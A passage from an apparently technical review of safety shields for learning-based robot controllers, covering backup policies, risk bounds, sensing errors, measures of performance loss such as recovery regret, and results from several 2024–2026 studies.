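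The limit on the risk of a whole run is the sum of the limits for its decisions, which are 0.01% each. A run of 200 decisions is therefore safe with a probability of at least 98%, and one of 1,000 decisions with at least 90%. These figures appear too favourable, because each ellipsoid limits the risk at one moment, while a recovery can fail at any of its steps. Li and Bastani multiply by the number of steps for this reason. Doing the same here for a 20-step recovery would raise the limit to about 0.2% per decision, and from 2% to 40% for a run of 200 decisions. The true risk is probably much lower, since a recovery that fails at one step often fails at the next as well.

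The theorem also has several assumptions:

- The designer already has a linear backup policy and an invariant set for it. In most of the tests, Goodall derived the policy from the true equations of motion, which a robot with unknown dynamics would not have.
- The disturbances have a known maximum, and small changes in state or action have limited effects.
- The Gaussian processes are well calibrated, meaning that their errors stay within a known multiple of the uncertainty they report.
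- The robot's possible future states really do follow a nearly Gaussian distribution.

Goodall tested the last assumption with 5,000 samples per time step. The cart-pole mostly passed. In the obstacle-avoidance tasks, which are closest to navigation, at least the last nine steps all failed. With so many samples, the test also detects departures too small to matter. But a limit of 1 in 10,000 depends on outcomes so rare that 5,000 samples contain hardly any.

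Calibration also takes time. Early in training, when the robot had little data, the shield failed to prevent some violations. By the end, it kept every run safe on all ten benchmark tasks. Among the methods that were always safe, it had the highest return, or tied for it, on seven of the ten tasks. The table shows four of these tasks, with the share of safe runs in brackets where it was below 100%. Reaching the goal in the obstacle tasks was worth 30 points.

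| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Model predictive shielding | Training with a limit on expected violations (CPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 152.0 (98%) |
| One obstacle, harder position | 22.9 | −1.8 | 15.3 (94%) |
| One obstacle and a boundary | 4.7 | −0.7 | 8.6 (90%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) |

Model predictive shielding had an easier problem here, because it received the exact dynamics and its tasks had no noise, but it still usually did worse on the obstacle tasks. However, the averages come from only five training runs, and results on the obstacle tasks varied widely between runs.

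The hopping robot's score is misleading. It earned one point for each of 1,000 steps without falling, plus a bonus for moving forward. The shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the robot stood still. Its invariant set was tiny compared with the range of a normal hop, and the shield treated almost every state as unrecoverable. Goodall also only estimated this set by simulation.

A learned model can make wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty if it lacks an important input. If the robot has trained only on dry floors and its state contains just position and speed, the model can't distinguish a wet floor from the dry ones it trained on. The Gaussian process then gives a small uncertainty, and the shield accepts actions from which the robot can't stop.

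### Without a description of the safe states

All these shields require knowledge of which states are safe. The method of Pflueger and Everett, described earlier, instead assumes that the robot cannot return from a dangerous state, and uses a simulator to plan a way back from every action it accepts. A run that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe. The return plans also form a backup policy, because the robot can follow them one after another back to where it started.

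Pflueger and Everett used the method as a shield during training. On the cart-pole, an unshielded learner broke the safety limits in 77.3% of its training runs. On a navigation task with a sinkhole between the robot and its goal, it did so in 4.6%. With the shield, neither task had any violations. The final reward on the navigation task was about 843 with the shield, 959 without it, and 782 with a shield that knew the true safe states. The two shielded results overlap within their uncertainty. Two earlier methods that learn to judge whether an action is reversible still had violations in 35% and 59% of cart-pole runs, because they have to make mistakes before they can judge well.

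The method assumes that an action is dangerous if the robot can't undo it, which suits hazards like sinkholes better than collisions with furniture. A robot that scrapes a table can usually back away, so the method would accept the scrape unless the simulator treats contact as irreversible. Pflueger and Everett's tests did this by ending the run at every collision, but the designer then still has to specify the danger in the simulator. The method also rejects harmless actions that the robot can't undo, such as rolling down a kerb it can't climb.

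The proof has a gap because the planner only has to find a way back to within a set distance of the earlier state. If one action changes the state by less than this distance, the new state already counts as a return, so the check succeeds without any plan, even if the robot has just driven over the edge of the hole.

### Late measurements and hidden obstacles

Even with a perfect model of the robot, the check starts from measurements that may be out of date. If a laser scan is 0.15 seconds old, a robot driving toward a wall at 2 m/s is 30 cm closer to it than the scan shows. A shield that knows the delay can correct for this by moving the simulated robot forward before the check. It also has to extend the area that people could have reached, by another 30 cm if they can walk at 2 m/s.

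Other errors come from what the robot can't observe, such as the floor behind a corner. The cautious approach is to treat all unseen space as occupied. Bastani and colleagues did this in a simulated hallway, with a vehicle that carried a laser scanner. Their shield accepted an action only if the vehicle could still stop within the area the scanner had shown to be free. The results followed the same pattern as in their other tests. Agrawal and Panagou's gatekeeper likewise checks each candidate trajectory against the safe region that the robot's sensors have established so far.

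This rule limits how fast the robot can approach a corner. If it has 50 cm of visible free floor ahead and brakes at 2 m/s², it can drive at up to 1.4 m/s and still stop in time. But a person may step out of the unseen area. If that person walks towards the robot at 2 m/s, the robot can drive at no more than 0.45 m/s if it is to be at rest when they meet, even if it reacts instantly.

The robot also has to look where it is going. A drone can fly in one direction while its camera points in another, and an exploring drone may turn the camera towards whatever reveals the most new space. *SEAMLiS* (2026) points out that the drone could then reach the edge of the known free space without having checked what lies beyond it. The paper adds a backup policy for the camera's direction, which turns the drone to face the way it is flying. Gatekeeper switches to this policy whenever the edge would otherwise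 drop out of view, and lets the drone look elsewhere the rest of the time.

None of this helps with an obstacle that the sensors report as free space. A laser beam can pass through a glass door, and a scanner mounted 20 cm above the floor may detect the legs of a table but not its top. The shield simulates only the objects on its map, so even if it ran three million recoveries with different gusts and floors, the simulated robot would drive through the glass without a collision in every one. The $3/K$ rule would then support a failure rate below one in a million, even though the real robot was about to crash.

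The risk of missing an object therefore adds to the risk that the shield calculates. If the sensors miss one relevant obstacle in 10,000 and the robot passes 200 on each mission, about 2% of missions include an obstacle missing from the shield's calculation. Repeated scans reduce this risk only if their errors are independent, but a scanner that misses a glass door once will probably miss it every time.

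Bastani and colleagues note that their method extends to partly observed states if the designer supplies a probability distribution for what the robot can't observe. Some of the simulated recoveries would then contain hidden obstacles, such as a glass door across the corridor or a child behind the sofa. The resulting failure rate is correct only if these obstacles are as common in the real building as in the distribution, and the robot's own sensors cannot measure how often they miss something.

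## How much performance the safety layer costs

Most precautions against uncertainty make a shield reject more actions. If a designer assumes weaker brakes, shrinks the safe set or treats unseen floor as occupied, the robot takes longer to reach its goal and may never reach it. Several measures of this performance loss are common, and some are easy to misread.

### What to measure

The intervention rate is the share of steps at which the shield overrides the learned policy. For filters that correct actions, the size of the corrections is more informative than their number. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) reports a measure called intervention effort. A conventional barrier filter makes the smallest correction it can at the current step, even if this leads to larger ones later. The paper's filter also uses a learned estimate of future interventions,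 and it cut mean effort by about half over 100 collision-avoidance cases.

Task completion is the share of runs in which the robot finishes its task within the time limit. The stuck rate is the share of runs in which it neither collides nor finishes, for example because it has frozen in a crowd. Time and distance lost are the extra seconds and metres the same robot needs for the same task when it has a shield.

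The average time lost to a shield can mislead if it leaves out failed runs. Suppose a robot without a shield completes five easy tasks in 20 seconds each and five hard ones in 60 seconds each, an average of 40 seconds. With a shield, it takes 25 seconds on each easy task and gets stuck on all the hard ones. Its average over completed tasks is 25 seconds, so the shield appears to make it faster. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) avoids this by counting every failed run at the maximum time. With a limit of 90 seconds, the shielded robot's average would be 57.5 seconds, although this figure depends on the limit. Researchers can also compare times only on tasks that both versions complete and report the failures separately.

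Decision time is how long the robot needs to choose an action. The average can hide slow steps, because some shields do most of their computation only after rejecting an action. In the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, planning a replacement action took 0.4 seconds on average, so a robot using that code would have to tolerate a delay of about that long whenever the shield intervened.

### Recovery regret

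None of these measures shows how much better the robot could have done at the moment the backup policy took over. Banerjee and colleagues define recovery regret for this purpose:

$$RR = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\Big[\, I_b(s)\,\big(V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi_b(s))\big)\Big].$$

$I_b(s)$ is 1 if the shield hands control to the backup policy in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. $V^*(s)$ is the highest return the robot could earn from $s$. $Q^*(s, \pi_b(s))$ is the return if it takes the backup policy's action once and acts optimally afterward. The average is over the states the shielded robot visits, with weights $\rho$ that sum to 1 and discount later steps by $\gamma$.

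For example, suppose reaching the door is worth 100 points and each step of delay reduces this by 1%, so $\gamma = 0.99$. A robot 20 steps from the door can still earn 81.79 points. If the backup policy keeps it in place for one step, it can earn 80.97, so the regret in that state is about 0.82. But if the shield rejects every action and the robot never moves, it loses 0.82 points at every step. Dividing the average regret by $1 - \gamma$ gives a total loss of 0.82 / 0.01 = 82 points, which is all the robot could have earned.

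For any shielded robot, the gap between its return and the best possible return equals the recovery regret divided by $1 - \gamma$, plus a similar term for the steps at which the learned policy acts. Recovery regret therefore separates losses due to the backup policy from losses due to a poorly trained network. The optimal value functions $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are unknown for any realistic task, so a designer has to estimate them, for instance with a slow offline planner. The planner should consider only safe routes, because otherwise the regret also includes reward that the robot could have earned only by breaking a safety requirement.

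### Few interventions can mean a timid policy

A low intervention rate suggests that the network has learned to avoid danger by itself, but it may also mean that the network stays so far from hazards that it never reaches the goal.

A shield may rarely intervene because the policy has learned to do the task safely, or because the policy is safe but achieves little. Both cases seem to occur in the results of Banerjee and colleagues for model predictive shielding on a robot that could accelerate in any direction. In one task, a rotating circular wall with a small opening surrounds the goal. The policy seems to have learned to get through the opening safely, since the shield intervened only 0.2 times per run and the average return of 11.6 equalled the best of any method tested. In another task, with fixed obstacles, the shield never intervened, but the return was only −1.8. When the same shield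 used planned recovery actions, it also never intervened in that task, and the return was 20.2.

Training with penalties can make a policy overcautious in the same way, even without a shield. In the hardest task, with two thick rotating walls, a policy trained with a penalty for unsafe steps had no violations but a return of −4.1, compared with 13.0 for the best method. Banerjee and colleagues report that in the tasks with moving obstacles, the penalty-trained policies quickly learned to avoid both the obstacles and the goal. A shield would have rejected almost none of such a policy's actions.

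With model predictive shielding, interventions often became more frequent as training went on, because the policy explored less and headed more directly for the goal, where obstacles blocked it. A rising intervention rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training is going worse.

### Why a shield is too conservative

When a shield reduces performance too much, the right remedy depends on the cause. If the robot logs every rejected action and the state in which the learned policy proposed it, an engineer can look for the cause by repeating the checks offline, changing one thing at a time.

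**Wide margins.** With a 20 cm margin, the shield in the wall example would prevent a robot moving at 2 m/s from accelerating within 1.51 m of the wall, instead of 1.31 m. The margin caused a rejection if the same action passes without it. Whether the margin is too wide depends on how much of it the robot uses in practice. If the robot has made 500 emergency stops and never ended up closer than 15 cm to an obstacle, it has used at most 5 cm. By the $3/K$ rule, fewer than about 0.6% of similar stops would use more.

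A safety margin can also vary with the situation. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) makes the filter more permissive when the learned policy is confident. In preliminary tests with small race cars, this filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter under the conditions it was designed for, and it was as safe as the most conservative fixed filter outside those conditions. The method needs a reliable confidence score, but the study of robots following spoken-style route instructions found that signals from a policy's outputs often predicted collisions poorly.

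A short horizon can make the shield reject safe actions. To identify rejections caused by the horizon, the shield can record why each simulation ended. The horizon caused the rejection only if the simulation ran out of steps before the robot reached either the invariant set or an unsafe state. Repeating those simulations with a longer horizon shows how many of the rejected actions were safe.

A weak backup policy can cause the shield to reject a safe action, because the simulated recovery ends in a collision that a different manoeuvre would have avoided, such as swerving around a pillar instead of braking. To detect this, the engineer can run a slow planner, with no time limit, from the state that follows each rejected action. The share of these states from which the planner finds a safe way out shows how much a better backup policy could gain.

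A backup policy that ignores the goal can reduce performance a lot, even if every rejection is correct, by stopping the robot where it could have driven around the obstacle. High recovery regret reveals this problem, as do long runs of interventions during which the robot gets no closer to its goal. Repeating the safety checks would not reveal it.

Learned filters can also be conservative because they lack information. Some of them work with a latent, a short list of numbers into which a neural network compresses the camera image. If a safe state and a dangerous one have the same latent, the filter has to treat them alike. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, group similar latents and actions into cells. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe examples and $b_j$ dangerous ones, they define the overlap as

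$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

The overlap is the share of safe examples in cells that also contain a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe examples if it is to accept none of the dangerous ones. If 150 of 1,000 safe examples are in mixed cells, the filter must refuse at least 15% of the safe examples. The overlap also depends on cell size. A single cell for everything would give 100%, and a separate cell for each example would give zero, so the measure is useful only for comparing latents at the same resolution.

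Mootz and colleagues compared three designs on a visual navigation task, with the same limit on the probability of accepting a dangerous action. A separate network trained only to recognise danger had the lowest overlap, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. An action counts as safe if the backup policy could still recover after it. The refusal rate doesn't reveal a weak backup policy, because actions that only a better backup could recover from count as dangerous.

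### A search for people in a burning building

*PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) measured collisions, task completion, intervention rates and decision times together. In its simulation, a robot searches for six stationary people in a building where a fire is spreading. The building is a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with rooms and corridors three cells wide. At each step the robot moves one cell or waits, and on risky terrain it may slip into a neighbouring cell. It can detect a person up to three cells away if no wall is in between. A run succeeds if the robot finds all six people within 500 steps.

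The learned policy is a neural network with a memory of earlier observations. The switching rule checks the robot's map rather than simulating a recovery. It accepts a move if the map shows no wall at the destination, and no person, fire or risky terrain there or in any open cell next to it.

The backup policy is a model predictive controller, which simulates sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. It looks four steps ahead, so with five possible actions there are up to 625 sequences. To allow for slips, it uses only cells whose four neighbours are also free. If it finds no permitted sequence, the robot waits. Unlike a backup that only brakes, it also tries to explore the building.

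Dimša and colleagues tested five controllers on the same 250 maps. In the table, harm includes both collisions and random damage from risky terrain.

| Controller | Success | Collisions per run | Harm per run | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 43% | 117.7 | 175.8 | 12 ms |
| Learned policy with shield | 30% | 0 | 12.0 | 40 ms |
| Shield with permanent switch | 40% | 0 | 12.1 | 53 ms |
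| Backup policy alone | 36% | 0 | 11.9 | 129 ms |
| Ordinary model predictive control | 94% | 0.2 | 6.5 | 274 ms |

The shield replaced about 37% of the learned policy's proposed actions. It eliminated the recorded collisions and reduced terrain damage from about 58 events per run to 12, but it also lowered the success rate from 43% to 30%.

The comparison makes the learned policy look better than it should, because its collisions had few consequences. When the robot drove into a wall or a person, the simulator counted a collision, left the robot where it was and let the run continue. A real robot might have broken down or injured someone after the first of the 118 collisions. Training also did little to discourage hitting walls, since the penalty was 0.1 points and the reward for finding a person was 10. This part of the simulation did not count driving into fire as a collision.

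The rule about risky terrain probably accounts for part of the lost success. The shield rejects any move by the learned policy into a mapped risky cell or next to one, and about 35% of the rooms have such terrain throughout. The robot must therefore detect the people in those rooms from a distance or enter under the backup policy, which may cross risky terrain. The rule is a wide margin in the sense described above, and testing the shield without it would show how much it reduces success.

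In the version with a permanent switch, the backup policy takes over once the robot has gone 40 steps without observing a new cell. The success rate rose to 40%, and the backup policy issued about 65% of all commands. In many runs, the robot still didn't find everyone. One possible reason is that the backup policy can't move the robot out of the corner of a room, because both neighbouring cells touch a wall. Dimša and colleagues did not determine whether the failures were due to cases like this, aimless exploration or the fire.

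Not all of these differences are reliable. The 40% success rate did not differ significantly from the learned policy's 43% ($p = 0.42$) or the backup policy's 36% ($p = 0.18$). The paper gives no test for the drop from 43% to 30%, but a rough calculation that treats all runs as independent gives a $p$-value of about 0.002 for the drop and about 0.02 for the rise from 30% to 40%. Compared with the backup policy alone, the version with the permanent switch observed significantly more of the building, found more people and took less than half the time per decision. All three versions with a learned policy used the same trained network, so another training run might give different results.

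Ordinary model predictive control did far better than every other controller, with 94% success and one collision in every five runs. It requires only the planned cells to be free, without a margin for slips, but slips were rare on these maps because the corridors had no risky terrain. Its fire forecast was also less pessimistic: it assumed that a burning cell ignites a flammable neighbour with a probability of 30% per step, while the backup policy assumed 100%. The true figure was 3%. Dimša and colleagues did not test these two differences separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap.

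### Fixed and adaptive margins

A second test by Dimša and colleagues shows more clearly how much a margin reduces performance. It used 500 larger maps with 12 people, corridors one to three cells wide and a limit of 300 steps. The test compared three controllers, none of which included a learned policy. The ordinary controller had no margin for slips, another always kept the one-cell margin, and the third kept it only where it estimated that the robot might slip.

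| Margin for slips | Completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 50.2% |
| Fixed | 35.0% | 34.4% |
| Adaptive | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The controller without a margin finished most often, but about half of its runs included a collision. If collisions count as failures, the adaptive margin moves from second place to first, and the fixed margin stays last. The fixed margin prevented collisions with walls and people, but it made corridors one or two cells wide impassable because every cell in them touches a wall. The adaptive margin also prevented those collisions, and it still let the robot through narrow corridors when the floor was firm. It took 14 more steps on average than having no margin and 13 fewer than the fixed margin, comparing each pair only on maps that both controllers completed.

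The fixed margin led to more contact with fire than having no margin. A possible reason, according to Dimša and colleagues, is that when the robot's own cell catches fire, the controller may keep the robot waiting there because a slip could push it back into the flames.

An adaptive margin depends on accurate sensing. When Dimša and colleagues added errors of up to 0.2 to the measured terrain risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, the robot had no collisions with walls or people in 250 runs. With errors of up to 0.4, such collisions occurred in nine runs, probably because the controller sometimes treated risky terrain as firm ground.

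### Guaranteeing arrival

Bastani's theorem covers avoiding collisions but not reaching the goal. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) addresses the latter with CALF-Wrapper, which combines a learned policy with a fallback controller that provably reaches the goal and stays there, though perhaps slowly or inefficiently. The wrapper does not check for collisions.

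To choose between the two controllers, the wrapper uses the critic, a network trained alongside the learned policy to estimate the return from each state. At the start of a run it stores the critic's value for the initial state. At each step it then does the following:

1. If the robot is in the goal region, the fallback acts.
2. If the critic's current value exceeds the stored value by at least a fixed amount $\nu$, the learned policy acts, and the current value replaces the stored one.
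3. Otherwise, the learned policy acts with probability $p\lambda^t$, where $t$ is the step number and $\lambda$ is less than 1.
4. In all remaining cases, the fallback acts.

The proof shows that the learned policy eventually stops acting. The critic's values have an upper limit $\bar v$, and each use of line 2 raises the stored value by at least $\nu$, so from a starting value of $v_0$ line 2 can be used at most $(\bar v - v_0)/\nu$ times. The probabilities in line 3 add up to at most $p/(1-\lambda)$, so with probability 1 the learned policy also acts only finitely often through line 3. From some step on, only the fallback acts, and it reaches the goal from wherever the robot is. If the fallback is only guaranteed to reach the goal with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, the wrapper has the same guarantee.

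The fallback must work from every state in which the learned policy might leave the robot. A controller that can get trapped in a dead end, such as the dynamic window approach, does not meet this requirement.

The guarantee also sets no time limit for reaching the goal. In one of the paper's settings for runs of 1,500 steps, $\lambda$ is about 0.9989, so at the end of a run the learned policy still acts on about 20% of steps outside the goal region. If the learned policy keeps driving the robot away from the goal, the fallback may take over too late to get it there before the run ends.

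Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks, with weak, medium and strong versions of each learned policy. The table shows results for an underwater vehicle that has to reach an opening at the surface while avoiding a contaminated zone, with 100 runs per entry. The percentages in the first column are the probability in line 3, averaged over a run. "Fallback" is the share of steps at which the fallback acted.

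| Controller | Weak policy: return | Arrived | Fallback | Strong policy: return | Arrived | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −660 | 100% | 100% | −660 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrapper, 0% | −1,148 | 100% | 88.8% | −560 | 100% | 87.9% |
| Wrapper, 10% | −1,889 | 100% | 82.9% | −498 | 100% | 83.4% |
| Wrapper, 50% | −4,042 | 45% | 50.6% | −521 | 100% | 80.2% |
| Wrapper, 95% | −5,647 | 10% | 9.2% | −537 | 100% | 79.1% |
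| Learned policy alone | −5,824 | 5% | 0% | −539 | 100% | 0% |

With the weak policy, the vehicle reached the goal in every run at the wrapper's two most cautious settings, but the fallback alone had a much higher return. With the strong policy, the wrapper had a higher return than the fallback at every setting, and at the 10% setting its return was also significantly higher than the learned policy's.

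The share of steps on which the fallback acted is hard to interpret as an intervention rate. With the strong policy at the 95% setting, the fallback still acted on 79.1% of steps, probably because the vehicle reached the goal early and spent most of the run there, where the fallback always acts.

In another task, a robot can collect a moving treasure on the way to its goal. With the strong policy, raising the setting from 10% to 70% reduced the share of runs that ended at the goal from 100% to 6%. The return still rose slightly, from 33.3 to 34.0, so a designer who looked only at the return would have chosen the 70% setting.

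A shield behind the wrapper would keep the robot safe but could remove the guarantee that it reaches the goal, because the shield might reject the fallback's actions forever. In principle, one controller could provide both guarantees by serving as the wrapper's fallback and the shield's backup policy, with the goal region as the invariant set. The shield would then accept a learned action only if this controller could still reach the goal safely afterwards. Checking this would require simulating the whole remaining trip with a model that stays accurate throughout. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, a one-minute trip means simulating 600 steps. Malaniya and colleagues leave a method with both guarantees to future work.

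### When the learned policy is worth keeping

A learned policy has to add something that a conventional controller cannot provide alone. In the wrapper experiments, whether it did depended on how well it was trained. Each level of training had 24 comparisons, covering four tasks and six settings. With weak policies, the wrapper earned a significantly higher return than the fallback alone in only one comparison and a significantly lower return in 15. With strong policies, it earned more than the fallback in 23, and in nine of those it also significantly outperformed the learned policy alone.

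Training can also reduce the need for the wrapper. Malaniya and colleagues trained other policies with an explicit limit on how often they failed to reach the goal. The best of these reached it in 99% to 100% of runs without a fallback, but their average returns were lower than the wrapper's at the 10% setting. These policies also had no guarantee of reaching the goal, and early in training some almost never did.

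In the search-and-rescue simulation, the main argument for the learned policy is speed. Ordinary model predictive control needed 274 ms per decision on one processor core. These results favour dropping the network if the robot can wait that long. At ten decisions a second, the planner is too slow, but both shielded versions average less than 100 ms per decision. The designer would still have to check how long the slowest steps take, when the backup policy has to plan. Evaluating many of the planner's 625 sequences in parallel could also remove the network's speed advantage.

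Putting a trivial policy behind the same backup and measuring the change in performance is a simple way to test how much the learned policy contributes. In the drone experiment by Hatch and colleagues, flying straight ahead led to far more collisions than the learned policy did with the same avoidance rule. Dimša and colleagues did not run this test, so it is unclear how much of their 40% success rate depended on what the network had learned.

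## Recovery that makes progress, and training with the shield in place

A backup policy that only brakes can leave a robot standing in front of an obstacle it could have driven around. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism of shields that replace the learned policy's action only when the policy is about to do something unsafe. Designers can give the shield a better replacement action, and they can train the policy with the shield in place so that it proposes fewer actions that the shield rejects. Dynamic model predictive shielding, which Banerjee and colleagues introduced in 2024, does both.

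### Planning the replacement action

The method keeps the acceptance test of model predictive shielding. If the learned policy's action leads to a recoverable state, the robot carries it out. After a rejection, a planner looks for the sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_n$ that solves

$$\max_{a_0, \dots, a_n}\ \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r(s_i, a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n, a_n)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i), \quad s_1, \dots, s_n \in \mathcal{R}.$$

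Here $r$ is the reward, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of recoverable states, and $Q$ is a neural network's estimate of the return after a given action in a given state. The training algorithm already learns $Q$ to improve the learned policy. The robot carries out only $a_0$, then repeats the procedure from its new state.

The sum covers the rewards over the next $n$ steps, and the last term estimates the rewards after that. Suppose an obstacle stands between the robot and its goal, with equally short routes on either side. A puddle on the right-hand route reduces the reward. Even if the puddle is too far away to appear in the simulation, the planner can choose the left-hand route, because $Q$ is lower on the right.

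The constraint requires that the ordinary backup policy can rescue the robot from every planned state. If that policy only brakes, the planner can't choose a fast swerve past a pillar during which the robot couldn't stop. It has to slow the robot down and then steer around the pillar.

Banerjee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search to find a plan. The planner samples ten random actions, simulates each and discards those that lead to unrecoverable states. It then repeatedly picks a promising branch and extends it in the same way. A complete five-step tree would have 100,000 branches, but the planner makes only 100 extensions and so examines about 1,000 states.

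If none of the first ten actions leads to a recoverable state, planning fails and the shield uses the ordinary backup action. This can happen often. If 10% of the possible actions are safe, ten random samples miss all of them 35% of the time.

### Why a wrong value estimate can't cause a collision

Bastani's safety proof requires every step to end in a recoverable state. An accepted learned action does so because the shield has tested it, and a planned action does so because the planner's constraint requires it. If planning fails, the agent takes the backup action, which the original proof covers.

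$Q$ only ranks plans that already satisfy the constraint, so a wrong estimate can slow the robot or send it the wrong way, but it can't lead it into an unrecoverable state. Banerjee and colleagues show an example from early in training, when $Q$ was still inaccurate. The robot had to pass through openings in two rotating walls. It spent much of the run trying to get through the second opening, and it retreated and was stuck for a while before it succeeded.

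The proof depends on the model. The method assumes deterministic dynamics and complete information about the surroundings, and an error in either can affect both the acceptance test and the planner.

### The regret bound at a horizon of five steps

Banerjee and colleagues also prove a bound on recovery regret, the expected return lost because a better action than the shield's was available. As the planner's number of samples grows without limit, the regret is at most of order $\gamma^n$. The bound rests on an inequality for a single intervention,

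$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s, a_0) \le 2B\gamma^n + \varepsilon_m,$$

where $B$ is the largest error of $Q$ in any state the robot could reach in $n$ steps. The term $\varepsilon_m$ is the amount by which a planner with $m$ samples falls short of the highest possible score, and it vanishes as $m$ grows.

The planner calculates the first $n$ rewards exactly, so its score for a plan is wrong by at most $B\gamma^n$. This error can lower the best plan's score and raise the chosen plan's score, which explains the factor of two.

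The paper doesn't give its value of $\gamma$. If it is 0.99, a common choice, planning five steps ahead multiplies the bound by about 0.95, reducing it from $2B$ with no planning to about $1.9B$. If $Q$ is wrong by up to 5 points, the bound allows a loss of 9.5 points at a single intervention, in tasks where the best average returns are about 13. It therefore guarantees very little about performance at the five-step horizon used in the experiments. Reducing the factor to 0.5 would take 69 steps, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon.

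The proof also has a gap, because it compares the planner's choice with the best plan overall, which the planner may not be allowed to choose. If the best route includes a swerve during which the robot couldn't brake in time, a longer horizon won't remove the loss.

The experiments give better evidence for planning. In the hardest task, a horizon of one step did much worse than five. Nine steps learned faster than five but ended at the same performance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bounds for these horizons are $1.98B$, $1.90B$ and $1.83B$, which are too close to explain why one step did so much worse.

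### Results on thirteen tasks

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 13 simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. Five tasks had no moving objects. The other eight combined four courses with two kinds of robot, one that could accelerate in any direction and one that steered with two separately driven wheels. On one course, obstacles moved in small circles along the robot's path. On the other three, one or two rotating walls surrounded the goal, each with a small opening. The table gives average results at the end of training for the ordinary and dynamic shields.

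| Robot and course | Interventions per episode, ordinary | Dynamic | Return, ordinary | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction, circling obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Any direction, one wall | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Any direction, two walls | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Any direction, two thick walls | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two wheels, circling obstacles | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
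| Two wheels, one wall | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Two wheels, two walls | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Two wheels, two thick walls | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

Interventions fell from an average of 90.4 to 21.3 per episode across the eight tasks, which matches the paper's reported 76% reduction. The paper's text also gives averages of 124.1 and 24.7, which do not match its table. The results for each task are more informative than the headline figure of 29% higher returns, because the gain ranges from zero with one wall to about 14 points in two tasks. For the two-wheeled robot among circling obstacles, the improvement was small compared with the variation between training runs.

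In the five tasks without moving objects, neither shield intervened at the end of training. The ordinary shield had a slightly higher return on a hill-climbing task, 85.1 compared with 81.2 for the dynamic shield. With a fixed obstacle between the start and the goal, two methods that only discourage violations during training earned 33.0 and 34.1 points, compared with 20.2 for the dynamic shield. However, those two methods averaged 0.9 and 6.4 violations per episode.

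Planning takes 0.4 seconds per intervention, so 24.2 interventions per episode require about 10 seconds of computing, although the Python code was unoptimised and ran on one processor thread. A real robot could follow its backup policy while the planner runs, since the safety proof allows this at any time. The planner would then have to start from the state the robot will be in when planning ends.

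The moving obstacles also followed fixed, known paths, and the robot could observe each wall's current rotation. A robot in a hospital corridor would not have that certainty. Bastani and colleagues extended the ordinary shield to random dynamics. Banerjee and colleagues expect that their method can be extended too, but they have not done so.

The ordinary shield's return of −0.9 with two thick walls was probably due to a failure of learning. The planner may choose only actions that lead to recoverable states, so the ordinary shield would have accepted the same actions from the learned policy, and a policy that passed both walls was possible under either shield. But whenever the robot triggered the ordinary shield while trying to enter the first opening, the backup policy pushed it back out. The robot gained little experience of what lay beyond, and by the end of training most runs still didn't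 get past the first wall. The planner took the robot through the opening, and the learned policy could learn from those actions.

### What to store after an intervention

Reinforcement learning improves a policy using records that each contain a state, an action, the reward and the next state. When the shield intervenes, the recorded action could be either the one the policy proposed or the one the shield took. In the earlier wall example, the robot is 1.30 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. The learned policy proposes to accelerate, but the shield brakes instead, and a tenth of a second later the robot is 1.11 m from the wall and moving at 1.8 m/s.

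Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four ways to store this:

- The proposed action with the actual outcome. The policy learns that accelerating here slows the robot down, which is true only while the shield is on.
- The proposed action with the actual outcome and a penalty for the intervention.
- The executed action with the actual outcome. The policy learns that braking slows the robot down, which is true with or without the shield.
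- Two records, one with the penalised proposal and one with the executed action.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the network that estimates returns, on the executed action and not only on the proposed one. Off-policy algorithms, such as SAC and TD3, can do this because they can learn from actions that another controller chose. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions, so the data violate this assumption when the shield brakes in a state where the policy almost never would.

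Banerjee and colleagues use TD3 and store two records when the shield rejects a proposed action. The record for the rejected action includes a large penalty and has no next state, because the robot never carried out that action.

### Replacing, projecting and masking

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways to keep a robot safe during training. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, chosen at random in the main tests. Projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Masking lets the network choose only among safe actions. All three used the same precomputed set of safe states.

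The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. The researchers trained every combination with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds.

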